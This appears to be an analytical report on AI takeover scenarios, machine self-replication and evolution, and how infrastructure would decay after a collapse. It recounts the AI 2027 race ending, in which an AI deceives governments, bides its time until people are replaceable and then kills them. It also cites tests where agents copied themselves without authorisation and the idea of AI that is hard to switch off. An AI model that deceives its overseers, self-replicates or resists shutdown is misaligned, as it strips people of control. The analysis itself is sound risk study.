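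### The "race" ending of AI 2027

Deception plays a much bigger part in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, the American company OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival despite signs that its AI is lying to developers. By December 2027, OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-5, advises senior members of the government, who trust it and can hardly work without it.

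In 2028 the AI persuades both countries that they need new weapons quickly. The countries set up special economic zones where most regulations don't apply. Displaced workers flock there for the high pay and build factories while the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month, about 240 times the average number of humanoids shipped per month in the first nine months of 2026.

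In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a shared successor that is supposed to help everyone flourish, but the American and Chinese systems have designed it to serve their own goals. People live on generous state payments, diseases disappear and trust in the AI grows. In mid-2030 the robot economy runs out of room to expand, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

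According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of controlling their future. The robots don't exist yet, so the AI still depends on human workers, and people could probably switch it off if they tried. Agent-5's successor waits until it has replaced its human maintainers before killing them, which fits the argument that an AI would be foolish to kill them too early.

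*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a LessWrong essay, similarly describes automating the economy as the hard part of a takeover and predicts that people would help because it would be profitable. A reader adds that an AI could automate only what it needs, such as computers, mining, transport and weapons, and ignore food and medicine. That would make self-sufficiency easier, though the AI would still need the whole chip supply chain.

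The three accounts place the point of no return at different stages:

| Account | Main cause | Point of no return | What happens to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production web | Competition between automated firms | People can't shut the firms' facilities without ruining themselves | They die as farmland and water run out |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions stop depending on people | Unknown | Anything from comfort without influence to extinction |
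| *AI 2027*, race ending | An AI deceives governments in an arms race | December 2027, before the robots | They live in luxury, then nearly all die in 2030 |

If *AI 2027* is right, people would lose control while the machines still seemed to depend on them, so counting robots would give a false sense of security. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, puts the important moment earlier. In an interview that Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says it comes when the time left before a loss of control is shorter than the time needed to learn how to control the systems. Most people Russell talks to think that moment has passed, but this is a guess, because nobody knows either length of time.

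In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thinks its storytelling makes it more persuasive than its forecasting deserves. Each event added to a story makes the story less likely, so the exact sequence almost certainly won't happen. The general pattern, in which people willingly build the machines and lose control before they notice, doesn't depend on that sequence.

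Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI 2027 scenario gives the attacker superhuman technology while leaving everyone else with roughly today's defences. Better AI could also help people stop diseases. This is a good objection if the defenders have AI they can trust. In the scenario they don't, because by 2030 the same AI controls nearly every important system.

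### How fast machines could multiply

In all three accounts, people would be displaced faster if machines could build more machines. Researchers call very rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, divide it into three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and factories reproduce without human workers, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss an argument that the physical economy could eventually double every week, and how far natural resources would limit that growth.

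*AI 2027* assumes a slower start, with the robot economy doubling in about a year if it had to operate on its own. One of its reference points is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is weak because a car factory gets its steel, chips and electricity from other industries, and cars can't build factories.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the fastest rate at which American industry could expand if robots replaced its workers. It uses the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of each industry's machinery and buildings. In the calculation, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Multiplying the cost of robots and chips by ten made little difference.

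Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are useless without extra workers. If an economy that reinvested everything would double in a year, one that reinvested a fraction s would double in:

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + s) years

The machine economy would double in 1.7 years if it reinvested half its output, which matches Binder's figure of 20 months. If it reinvested a fifth, it would double in 3.8 years. People could therefore keep most of the output for themselves and still see growth much faster than any large economy has sustained.

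The start would be slower because hardly any suitable robots exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then doubles again in two, while robot production rises to tens of millions a year.

These figures assume AI that can do any work people do, including controlling robots. They also rely on input-output tables, which show how much an industry buys but not whether anyone could build a second copy of its supplier. Assuming a higher price for chips doesn't account for this. Chips are a small part of total spending, but an economy that can't make another extreme ultraviolet machine can't make more of the most advanced chips at any price. A doubling time of one or two years is therefore reasonable for a machine economy that has already achieved closure, but too short for one that hasn't.

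### Heat

Growth at that speed would soon run into the temperature of the planet. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Six doublings from today's level would give:

20 × 2⁶ = 1,280 terawatts

1,280 ÷ 122,000 = about 1% of absorbed sunlight

The world uses roughly 620 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 19.6 terawatts. About 173,500 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, and clouds, ice and land reflect about 30% of it. Spread over the planet's 510 million square kilometres, the absorbed sunlight averages 239 watts per square metre. One percent of that is about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.3 or so trapped by the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1750.

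At the usual estimate of 3°C of warming for 3.9 watts per square metre, this much waste heat would eventually warm the planet by a little under 2°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. Two more doublings would raise that to about 7°C.

The count of six doublings starts from a machine economy that already uses as much energy as all of humanity. Data centres averaged only about 47 gigawatts in 2024, and reaching 1% of sunlight from there would take nearly 15 doublings. Once machines matched humanity's current energy use, the remaining six doublings would take roughly 6 to 12 years at Binder's growth rates, if energy use grew as fast as output.

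The calculation works best for nuclear power, which releases heat that wouldn't otherwise reach the surface. Solar panels use sunlight that is already arriving, so over dark ocean they would add little heat. They would add more over pale desert sand, which reflects perhaps 35% of sunlight, while a panel reflects about 10%. Panels there absorb an extra 25% of the sunlight and turn only about 20% into electricity, so every 20 units of electricity come with about 25 units of extra heat. A nuclear plant would release about 60 units of heat to generate the same amount of electricity, because it converts only about a third of its heat.

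Solar power would also take a lot of land. At about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, panels laid edge to edge would have to cover 30 million square kilometres, the area of Africa, to supply power equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

A machine economy could harm people without anyone intending it. A few degrees of warming would make data centres more expensive to cool but could ruin harvests, so machines running the economy without regard for people would have little reason to limit warming to a level people could bear. They could avoid some of the warming by using energy more efficiently or moving industry into space.

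### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of this could happen suddenly. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

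Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of testing on real roads, although a program can teach itself chess in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big economic effects to take decades, with people staying in charge and much of their work consisting of controlling AI.

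Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a finding from August 2024 that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Two years later, Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But software was always likely to change first, so this is weaker evidence of how quickly a steelworks can change.

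Binder replies that AI able to do people's jobs could learn a company's existing methods, so it would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new machine. A few years' delay would also matter little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Fortune (2026) describes a statement in which more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. They presented this as a possibility to prepare for.

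In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added a condition, calling the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". That narrows the disagreement, because an AI that could suddenly do nearly all human work would be such a discontinuity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, and slow adoption wouldn't settle that dispute.

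Slow adoption is a strong objection to *AI 2027*, in which the whole economy changes within three years. It matters much less for *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the mechanisms that paper describes could work over fifty years as well as five. The extra time would help people only if they used it to keep their influence.

### Materials and permits

A machine economy would also need ore, land and permission to build. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, lists factory construction times and regulations among the bottlenecks that lead sceptics to expect change to take decades.

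Binder thinks materials would slow growth without stopping it. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Jobs that only people can do would also be a limited obstacle. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, moving all the workers to the remaining one would let production grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

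Regulation could be a stronger obstacle, because governments might refuse to allow the robots. Binder answers that some country would always allow them and become so rich and well armed that others would follow. Binder underestimates the countries that control essential suppliers. The Netherlands and Taiwan could restrict almost everyone's supply of the most advanced chips for years, even if a government elsewhere allowed the robots. This obstacle would weaken as other countries learned to make chipmaking equipment themselves.

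### Owners and voters

Even a fully automated company has owners. If its AI does what the shareholders want, the company will pay them dividends, which they can spend on food, houses and clean water. The production web seems to require companies to stop serving their shareholders, and it isn't obvious why every company would do that. People also might not need a large claim on such an economy. If the world economy grew to a hundred times its current size, 1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today.

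This is probably the best economic objection to the production web, but it has two gaps. It assumes that owners know what their companies are doing. In Critch's story, the firms' real goals come from training that nobody fully understands, and board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. It also assumes that owners' claims will remain enforceable. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which kept its estates during the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to industrialists. A government that needed neither workers nor soldiers could go further and take people's property.

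Ownership also protects only the owners, and most people have few or no shares. They would depend on tax-funded public payments, and therefore on their votes. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the developers solve the technical problem and a small committee ends up controlling the AI. People survive and prosper because the committee happens to use its power fairly well. Voters would be in a much stronger position if they secured legal rights to a share of the output while governments still needed their work.

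### AI systems that value people

The AI systems running companies and governments might care about people, in which case they could refuse to buy the last farmland or to heat the planet past what people can bear. Critch suggests both giving all such systems strong preferences against displacing people and reducing the competition that rewards it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that good behaviour by each system isn't enough. One AI might faithfully cut a firm's costs and another might draft a tax law as instructed, yet the combined result could leave people with less and less. This argument is convincing for systems that only follow instructions, but weaker for systems that care about the overall outcome, because they could notice the trend and might be better than people at agreeing to stop it. However, nearly all of the systems would have to care about the outcome, or the ones that didn't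 could outcompete the rest.

How much AI systems care about people also matters. According to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the chimpanzee population has fallen by 80% over about a century, even though killing chimpanzees is illegal. Many people like chimpanzees and some give money to protect them, but others want their forests for farms and timber. AI systems that valued people only as much as people value chimpanzees might pass laws to protect them and still take most of their land.

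## Whether machines could evolve into an ecosystem of their own

A weed can take over a field without planning anything, because it copies itself and the copies best suited to the field leave the most offspring. Machines might take over an environment the same way, even if no AI were clever enough to run a power grid or deceive a government.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea that machines could evolve to 1863. That year Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin, suggested in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper that people were creating their own successors. He expected the machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed someone to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

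In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler argued that machines could reproduce even though no machine gives birth to another. Clover needs bees to carry its pollen, yet nobody denies that it reproduces. People could play the same role for machines, and a whole society of machines could reproduce together even if none of them could copy itself.

Later writers imagined machines trying to reproduce without people. In Joseph Kelleam's 1939 story "Rust", robots outlive humanity and try to build more of their kind before they corrode, but fail. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories keep running after a war and use up the materials that the survivors need. The survivors trick the factories into fighting each other over scarce metal, but the story ends with a factory scattering seeds that will grow into new ones.

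Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) takes this idea furthest. A spaceship's crew finds a desert planet where machines from a wrecked alien ship have competed for millions of years. The large, clever machines have died out, and the survivors are tiny metal "flies" that live on sunlight. They are almost helpless alone, but they gather into clouds that can wipe the memory of a person or a computer.

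Kelleam's robots are closer to existing machines than Lem's swarm is, because they depend on salvage and can't build their own replacements. Lem's swarm would require machines that can copy themselves using whatever materials they find in a desert.

### Three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what evolution by natural selection requires:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ.
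- **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population.
- **Unequal reproduction.** Some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others because of how they differ.

These conditions don't mention genes or cells, so machines could meet them. How fast selection works depends on the length of a generation. Suppose a new variant leaves 1% more copies per generation than the old one. Then:

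ratio of new to old after n generations = starting ratio × 1.01ⁿ

A variant that starts with one copy for every million copies of its rival catches up after about 1,390 generations. That is less than two months for a program that copies itself every hour, but nearly 1,400 years for a factory that takes a year to build a copy of itself.

Inheritance also has to be accurate but not perfect. Useful changes are lost within a few generations if copying introduces too many errors, but nothing new appears if copying is perfect and nothing else alters the copies.

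### Where digital evolution stalled

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray tested these ideas in Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions. The system flipped bits at random to create variation and deleted old and faulty programs when memory filled up.

Parasites soon appeared. Some had only 45 instructions and no copying code, so they copied themselves by running a neighbouring program's code. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved ways to take processing time from the parasites. Programs that copied themselves without help shrank to as few as 22 instructions.

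Ray hadn't designed any of this. Later changes, though, were mostly variations on the same tricks, and the programs didn't keep getting more complex. Ray then spread Tierra across a network of computers, hoping for something like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, but that didn't happen.

Tierra gives Lem's idea some support, because simple programs beat complicated ones when copying quickly was all that mattered. It also suggests why such an ecosystem might stay primitive. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used a similar system, Avida, to see whether programs could evolve a difficult logical operation. Programs in 23 of 50 populations managed it when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but none did when they rewarded only the difficult one.

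Some of the biggest advances in evolution on Earth came when separate individuals combined into a new kind of individual, as cells did in animals. Biologists disagree about whether evolution tends to produce such transitions. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) contrasts the view that they were accidents that might never have happened with the view that any evolution that keeps producing novelty will eventually produce them.

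Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried a similar experiment with very small language models. Each model produces a text that is both the program for building its offspring and the material the offspring learns to repeat, much like the plan in von Neumann's self-copying machine. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring texts were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all fatal, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. When Hintze added passages that the computer never ran, later generations inherited some harmless errors. Selection could also improve the models.

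The original text was 1,791 characters long, so the error rate was roughly one in every 5,400 characters. At that rate, a text of 100,000 characters would be copied without error about once in 120 million attempts. A complicated replicator would have to copy itself far more accurately.

### Selection among AI companies' products

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems can evolve without copying themselves. Companies offer different systems, base new ones on old ones, and expand or imitate the ones that succeed. Web browsers evolved this way. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology.

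Hendrycks then argues that competition will favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, a company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" may do better than one that tells its AI never to break it. Systems that only appear useful, or that are hard to switch off, may also spread. As AI systems take over designing their successors, people have less influence over later systems.

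The case that AI products can evolve is fairly strong. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) formally proves that, under certain conditions, whole trained models and their descendants have heredity, variation and unequal reproduction. But the proof doesn't show that these models will become selfish.

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that whether machines could evolve into an ecosystem of their own depends on who controls their reproduction. Many dog breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. Dogs met all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction), and selection made them less selfish. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich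 add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI for war.

This is a good answer to the claim that selection by itself produces selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about companies, which select for what sells. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems able to evolve may soon emerge. They expect selection to favour greater cognitive ability, which could weaken human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work. The reverse happened in Tierra, where a program gained nothing from abilities that didn't help it copy itself.

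Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry replied that they overstate how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he nevertheless takes the danger of uncontrolled evolution seriously, because the replicators that best evade people's attempts to destroy them go on to reproduce. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated.

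In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding could fail too, because breeders have to judge a complicated AI by its behaviour, and testing may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Müller and his colleagues want governments to act before the danger is obvious.

### Copying without error

An AI that escaped its breeders still might not evolve, because computers can copy files almost perfectly. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. If the equipment flipped one bit in a million billion, only about one copy in 900 would contain an error. Comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from each file, would catch practically all of those errors.

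Hintze concludes that a language model copying its own weights can reproduce but can't evolve. Selection usually lowers mutation rates, since most mutations with any effect are harmful. Living things can't reduce their rate to zero, but a language model can. An AI with long-term goals would also have a reason to do so, because an altered copy might have different goals and compete with it.

Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent AI systems might instead redesign themselves deliberately. That could be very dangerous, but the development would be planned, with an intelligence in charge of the machines.

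Exact copying doesn't completely rule out evolution, though. Besides a model's weights, an AI agent has instructions, saved notes and tools, and if it changed these before copying itself, the copy would inherit the changes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose assessing the whole system around a model and setting measurable limits for when regulators should step in.

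### Tests of self-copying

AI agents can already make working copies of themselves in tests. In *SOCK* (2025), eight leading models succeeded in 65% of the combinations of model and task. The tasks ranged from copying within one computer to copying to another, which is harder. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure probably understates what current ones can do.

Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They say this isn't yet evolution, but could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

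These results matter more for containment than for evolution. A thousand identical copies would be much harder to shut down than one, even if they never changed. For now, large models are too big to spread easily, and Hintze expects that people would easily detect one doing so in secret. It also isn't yet practical for a large model to reproduce by teaching a new one from scratch. In Hintze's test with a small pre-trained model, the offspring gained only part of its parent's knowledge, and training took billions of words or word fragments and days of computing.

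Smaller programs can hide more easily, but that hasn't made them evolve. The Conficker worm infected computers for years, yet its makers wrote the new versions. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses have no source of mutations.

### Robots from a factory

Robots vary and some designs sell better than others, but robots don't have offspring. A factory builds them from design files, so a robot that survives ten years in a desert doesn't pass on whatever helped it survive unless somebody changes the files. If factories stopped making robots, harsh conditions would destroy the weaker ones first and eventually all of them.

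Butler's clover example suggests looking at the whole industry instead. Mines, factories and robots might reproduce together as a set, with their designs kept in a shared computer. To do this without people, the industry would have to make nearly all its own parts. Evolution through accidental errors would also be slow, because each new set of factories would take months or years to build. An AI could deliberately improve the designs much faster.

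Researchers in evolutionary robotics let robot designs vary and compete, but *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* acknowledges that people design the replicator by hand. *Robot Evolution* warns that evolving robots could do serious harm even if they were only as intelligent as animals, since large numbers of them could cooperate as ants and wasps do. That warning seems right, but only once the robots can reproduce.

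### Machines that consume living matter

Microscopic machines that copy themselves would not need long between generations. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that such machines might one day turn plants and animals into copies of themselves, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen. The simplest such machine would need about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds or so to copy itself. If nothing else limited its growth, the total mass after t seconds would be:

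M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

The world's living things contain enough carbon to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of self-copying machines. Starting from a single machine of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, with a copying time of 100 seconds, the machines would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Heat would slow them down enormously. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of machines releases about 100 million joules, and that the population roughly doubles in its final round of copying. The faster that round goes, the hotter the Earth gets:

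| Average temperature of the Earth's surface in the model | Shortest time for the final doubling |
| --- | --- |
| 8°C (no added heat) | Never finishes |
| 12°C | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100°C | 12 days |

Freitas concludes that machines that warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume everything. It might take longer, because he also estimates that the doublings slowed by heat would together take about twice as long as the last one. Shortages could also slow the machines, since some of the designs he considered need a lot of sulphur and living things contain little.

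McCluskey objects that the machines could destroy everything without converting all of it. If they turned a tenth of the living matter around them into copies and stored the rest, they might spread ten times as fast before heat became a problem. This makes the 20-month figure a much less reliable estimate of how long people would have. Freitas also relies on people monitoring the planet and destroying the machines early, but people might be unable to do this after losing control of their infrastructure.

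The better reason to doubt the scenario is that nobody needs such machines. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that microscopic machinery could make things while fixed in place inside a small factory and supplied with special chemicals and instructions. It couldn't move around, live on natural materials or mutate. A machine that could survive in the wild would be much harder to design and have little commercial use. Freitas likewise thinks such a machine is very unlikely to arise by accident.

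Phoenix and Drexler's argument rules out the easiest route to grey goo, in which machines escape from an ordinary factory and multiply. It doesn't rule out somebody building self-replicating machines as a weapon, and Phoenix and Drexler considered weapons a more pressing danger than runaway factories.

### Which conditions are met today

| Population | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal reproduction |
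| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI models on the market | Yes, mostly by design | Yes | Yes, mostly through human choices |
| AI agents that copy themselves in tests | No, if the copies are exact | Yes | Not shown |
| Programs in Tierra and similar experiments | Yes, from random errors | Yes | Yes, on computers that people run |
| Factory-built robots | Yes, mostly by design | Only through design files | Yes, through human choices |
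| Microscopic replicators that eat living matter | None exist | None exist | None exist |

AI models on the market already meet all three conditions, but people do most of the selecting. No known population of machines meets them without people, except in experiments.

Software is much closer than robots to evolving into an ecosystem. AI agents can copy themselves, so they would mainly need copies that persist and pass on useful changes. But a software ecosystem would still stop when its servers did. Evolution wouldn't make it easier to develop machines that could replace those servers, because selection can't improve a self-copying industry until one exists.

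## What would be left, from the first day to a million years

If the power failed for good before machines had an industry of their own, the world would be full of computers that were switched off but, at first, mostly undamaged. How long they stayed usable would determine whether survivors could restart anything, and whether a few machines could keep running on parts taken from the rest.

After a real collapse, survivors would strip copper from cables, carry off solar panels and repair what they could. Useful equipment would disappear from towns sooner than in most accounts of this world, in which everyone has vanished. A few machines would last longer because somebody looked after them.

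### The inventory

In 2020 Emily Elhacham, Ron Milo and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute estimated that everything people have made and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all living things. Most of it is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. They found that the total doubles about every 20 years, which would bring it to 1.35 trillion tonnes by now. The geologist Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimated 30 trillion tonnes, but they also counted ploughed soil and seabed disturbed by trawlers.

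Electronics are a tiny part of this. The UN's *The global E-waste Monitor 2024* (2024) estimates that people threw away 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment in 2022, 82% more than in 2010, and expects 82 million tonnes in 2030. If the total rises by the same amount each year, this year's would be about 72 million tonnes, or nearly 9 kilograms per person. Only 22.3% of the 2022 waste was documented as properly recycled. The figures include fridges and washing machines, so they are a poor guide to the number of chips.

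Commercial directories list more than 10,000 data centres, but no official body counts the AI chips inside them. Battery capacity is easier to estimate. The International Energy Agency counted almost 58 million electric cars at the end of 2024. Even at 50 kilowatt-hours each, their batteries would hold about 2.9 terawatt-hours, less electricity than the world uses in an hour.

Satellites have the best records, because governments track them. *Satellite statistics*, on the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, listed 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026, among 35,163 catalogued objects weighing 18,154 tonnes in total. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) gives a higher count of 44,964 objects for the end of 2025, mainly because it includes about 11,000 that it can't trace to a launch. ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* gives a model-based estimate of 1.2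 million smaller pieces of debris, between 1 and 10 centimetres across.

### A timeline

In this table, "measured" means somebody has observed the process, "calculated" means it follows from known rates, and "imagined" means it is an informed guess.

| Time after the collapse | Still running | Could be restarted | Dead | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First weeks | Off-grid solar equipment, most satellites | Most computers, vehicles, dams and wind farms | Melted reactors, flooded equipment | Mostly calculated |
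| Ten years | Some solar equipment, some high satellites | Computers that stayed dry, some dams | Most car batteries, nearly all low satellites | Partly measured, partly calculated |
| A century | Perhaps a few satellites and very simple devices | A few well-stored computers, after repairs | Nearly everything else | Mostly imagined |
| Ten thousand years | Perhaps one purpose-built clock | No electronics | All computers and power stations | Imagined |
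| A million years | Reflectors in high orbits | Nothing | Everything else | Orbits calculated, the rest imagined |

### The first weeks

Most grids would go dark within days, and pumps would stop with them. Tolomia reports that New York's subway normally pumps out about 13 million gallons of water a day and would begin to flood within about 36 hours. According to the University of Maryland lecture *The future of life on Earth*, the tunnels would be full within two days and water would spill into the streets.

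When Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan in 2012, salt water got into the telephone cables under the streets. Much of the copper was beyond repair, and the phone company Verizon replaced it with fibre. Many buildings keep their electrical switchgear and telephone connections in the basement, so water could ruin them while the computers upstairs stayed dry.

Fire would threaten the rest. The Maryland lecture predicts that lightning would ignite dead leaves and rubbish within a few years, and says fires might envelop most towns. This is a guess, and the extent of the fires would depend on the climate. Large data centres often stand apart from other buildings, so a fire in the nearest town might not reach them.

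### How electronics age when they are switched off

Damp would be the most widespread problem. A data centre's cooling system controls the humidity. Once it stops, the air inside gradually becomes as humid as the air outside, and water condenses on cold metal. Above about 60% relative humidity, thin films of water form on circuit boards, and dust and salt dissolved in them corrode copper and solder. How long the hardware lasts may therefore depend more on the roof than on the chips. Flat roofs typically last 20 to 30 years, but a drain blocked by leaves could make one leak much sooner.

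Some parts fail even in dry air:

- **Batteries** lose charge on their own. If the voltage in a lithium-ion cell falls too low, copper inside it dissolves and can cause a short circuit when somebody recharges it. A car's ordinary lead-acid battery can be ruined after a year or two without charging.
- **Electrolytic capacitors**, which smooth the current in power supplies, contain a liquid that slowly escapes. Their chemistry ages about half as fast for every 10°C drop in temperature, so a capacitor rated for 5,000 hours at 105°C should in theory last 146 years at 25°C. Manufacturers usually promise no more than about 15 years, because the rubber seals perish.
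- **Flash memory** stores data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away. An industry standard requires a worn consumer drive to keep its data for only one year without power at 30°C. A new drive might manage ten years or more.

Flash memory gradually loses its data, so a data centre could have working processors but no readable copy of the AI model they used to run. The small flash chips that hold a computer's start-up code are usually specified to keep data for about 20 years, so eventually many boards wouldn't start even with a good power supply. Hard disks and magnetic tape keep data longer, and Microsoft has written data into glass that it expects to remain readable for thousands of years. To be restarted, an AI would need a person or robot to make such a copy and later read it.

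Electronics can survive for 50 years when people store them well. In 2019 enthusiasts in California got an Apollo guidance computer from the 1960s working again. This is weak evidence that an AI server would last as long, because the Apollo computer stored its programs in wires threaded through magnetic rings, which don't leak charge, and its circuits were enormous by modern standards.

Water that reaches old electronics can also dissolve and carry away lead from solder, cadmium from older batteries, and nickel and cobalt from newer ones. Researchers have measured high lead levels in soil and in children's blood around Guiyu, a Chinese town where workers burned scrap electronics and bathed them in acid. Equipment rusting in a building would release its metals much more slowly, but they would stay in the ground for a very long time. According to the Maryland lecture, the lead from twentieth-century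 car exhausts will take roughly 30,000 years to disperse.

### Pripyat after forty years

Pripyat, in Ukraine, is the best-observed case of an abandoned modern city. Soviet authorities evacuated its roughly 49,000 residents on 27 April 1986, the day after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant about three kilometres away.

Photographs now show trees growing through the streets, and Tolomia describes buckled pavements and foundations. Part of a school collapsed in 2005, less than 20 years after the evacuation. Most of the concrete apartment blocks still stand, but their windows are broken and their roofs leak, and electronics corrode fastest in these conditions.

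The nuclear plant had the same climate and worse contamination, yet staff kept its last reactor generating electricity until December 2000, so maintenance made most of the difference.

Pripyat is an imperfect model of an abandoned city. People caused some of the damage, as looters took metal and appliances and clean-up crews threw out contaminated belongings. Some buildings also stayed in use for years after the evacuation. Firefighters still work in the surrounding exclusion zone, but there would be none after a worldwide collapse.

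Animals have done much better than the buildings. A 2015 study that Tolomia describes found that the zone had about seven times as many wolves as nearby nature reserves, and about as many elk and deer as the reserves.

How far the rest of the world would resemble Pripyat depends partly on the fallout from other reactors. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* wrongly claims that overheating would cause nuclear explosions. Reactor fuel can't explode like a bomb, though steam or hydrogen can blow a building apart. The article quotes Zalasiewicz, who expects the damage to be "relatively minor and local", but its own figures fit his view only for the worst contamination. Chernobyl's exclusion zone covers about 2,600 square kilometres, so 440 such zones, one for each reactor, would cover less than 1% of the world's land. Lighter fallout from Chernobyl reached about 150,000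 square kilometres, and 440 areas of that size would equal 44% of the land. The real area would be smaller, because many reactors are close together and some fallout would land in the sea. Both levels of contamination would make it more dangerous for survivors to search for computers.

### A hundred years

Estimates of how long buildings would last vary widely. According to the University of Maryland lecture, Manhattan's skyscrapers would topple within decades as water corrodes their foundations. Tolomia's estimate is that serious damage would occur in 10 to 20 years but most steel towers would last a century or more. Several towers in Detroit stood empty for two or three decades and developers still restored them, which supports the longer estimate.

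Tolomia also expects most bridges to last 100 to 300 years, and paved roads in wet climates to break up within 10 to 20. Carlton Basmajian, a planning researcher quoted by Popular Science, thinks big highways in dry regions would be among the longest-lasting structures on the surface. Vehicles might therefore still be able to cross deserts long after cities had become impassable.

Dams would be important to anyone trying to restart a power supply. The Maryland lecture suggests that large ones such as Hoover Dam might generate electricity for years, but that unmaintained dams would leak and burst within decades to centuries. A burst dam would flood whatever lay downstream, including data centres built there for the cheap power.

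Very little would still be running after a century, though some devices might be. The Oxford Electric Bell, a laboratory device at Oxford University, has rung almost continuously since 1840 on its original batteries. It has lasted because it uses a minute current and sits under glass, but any computer would be harder to keep running.

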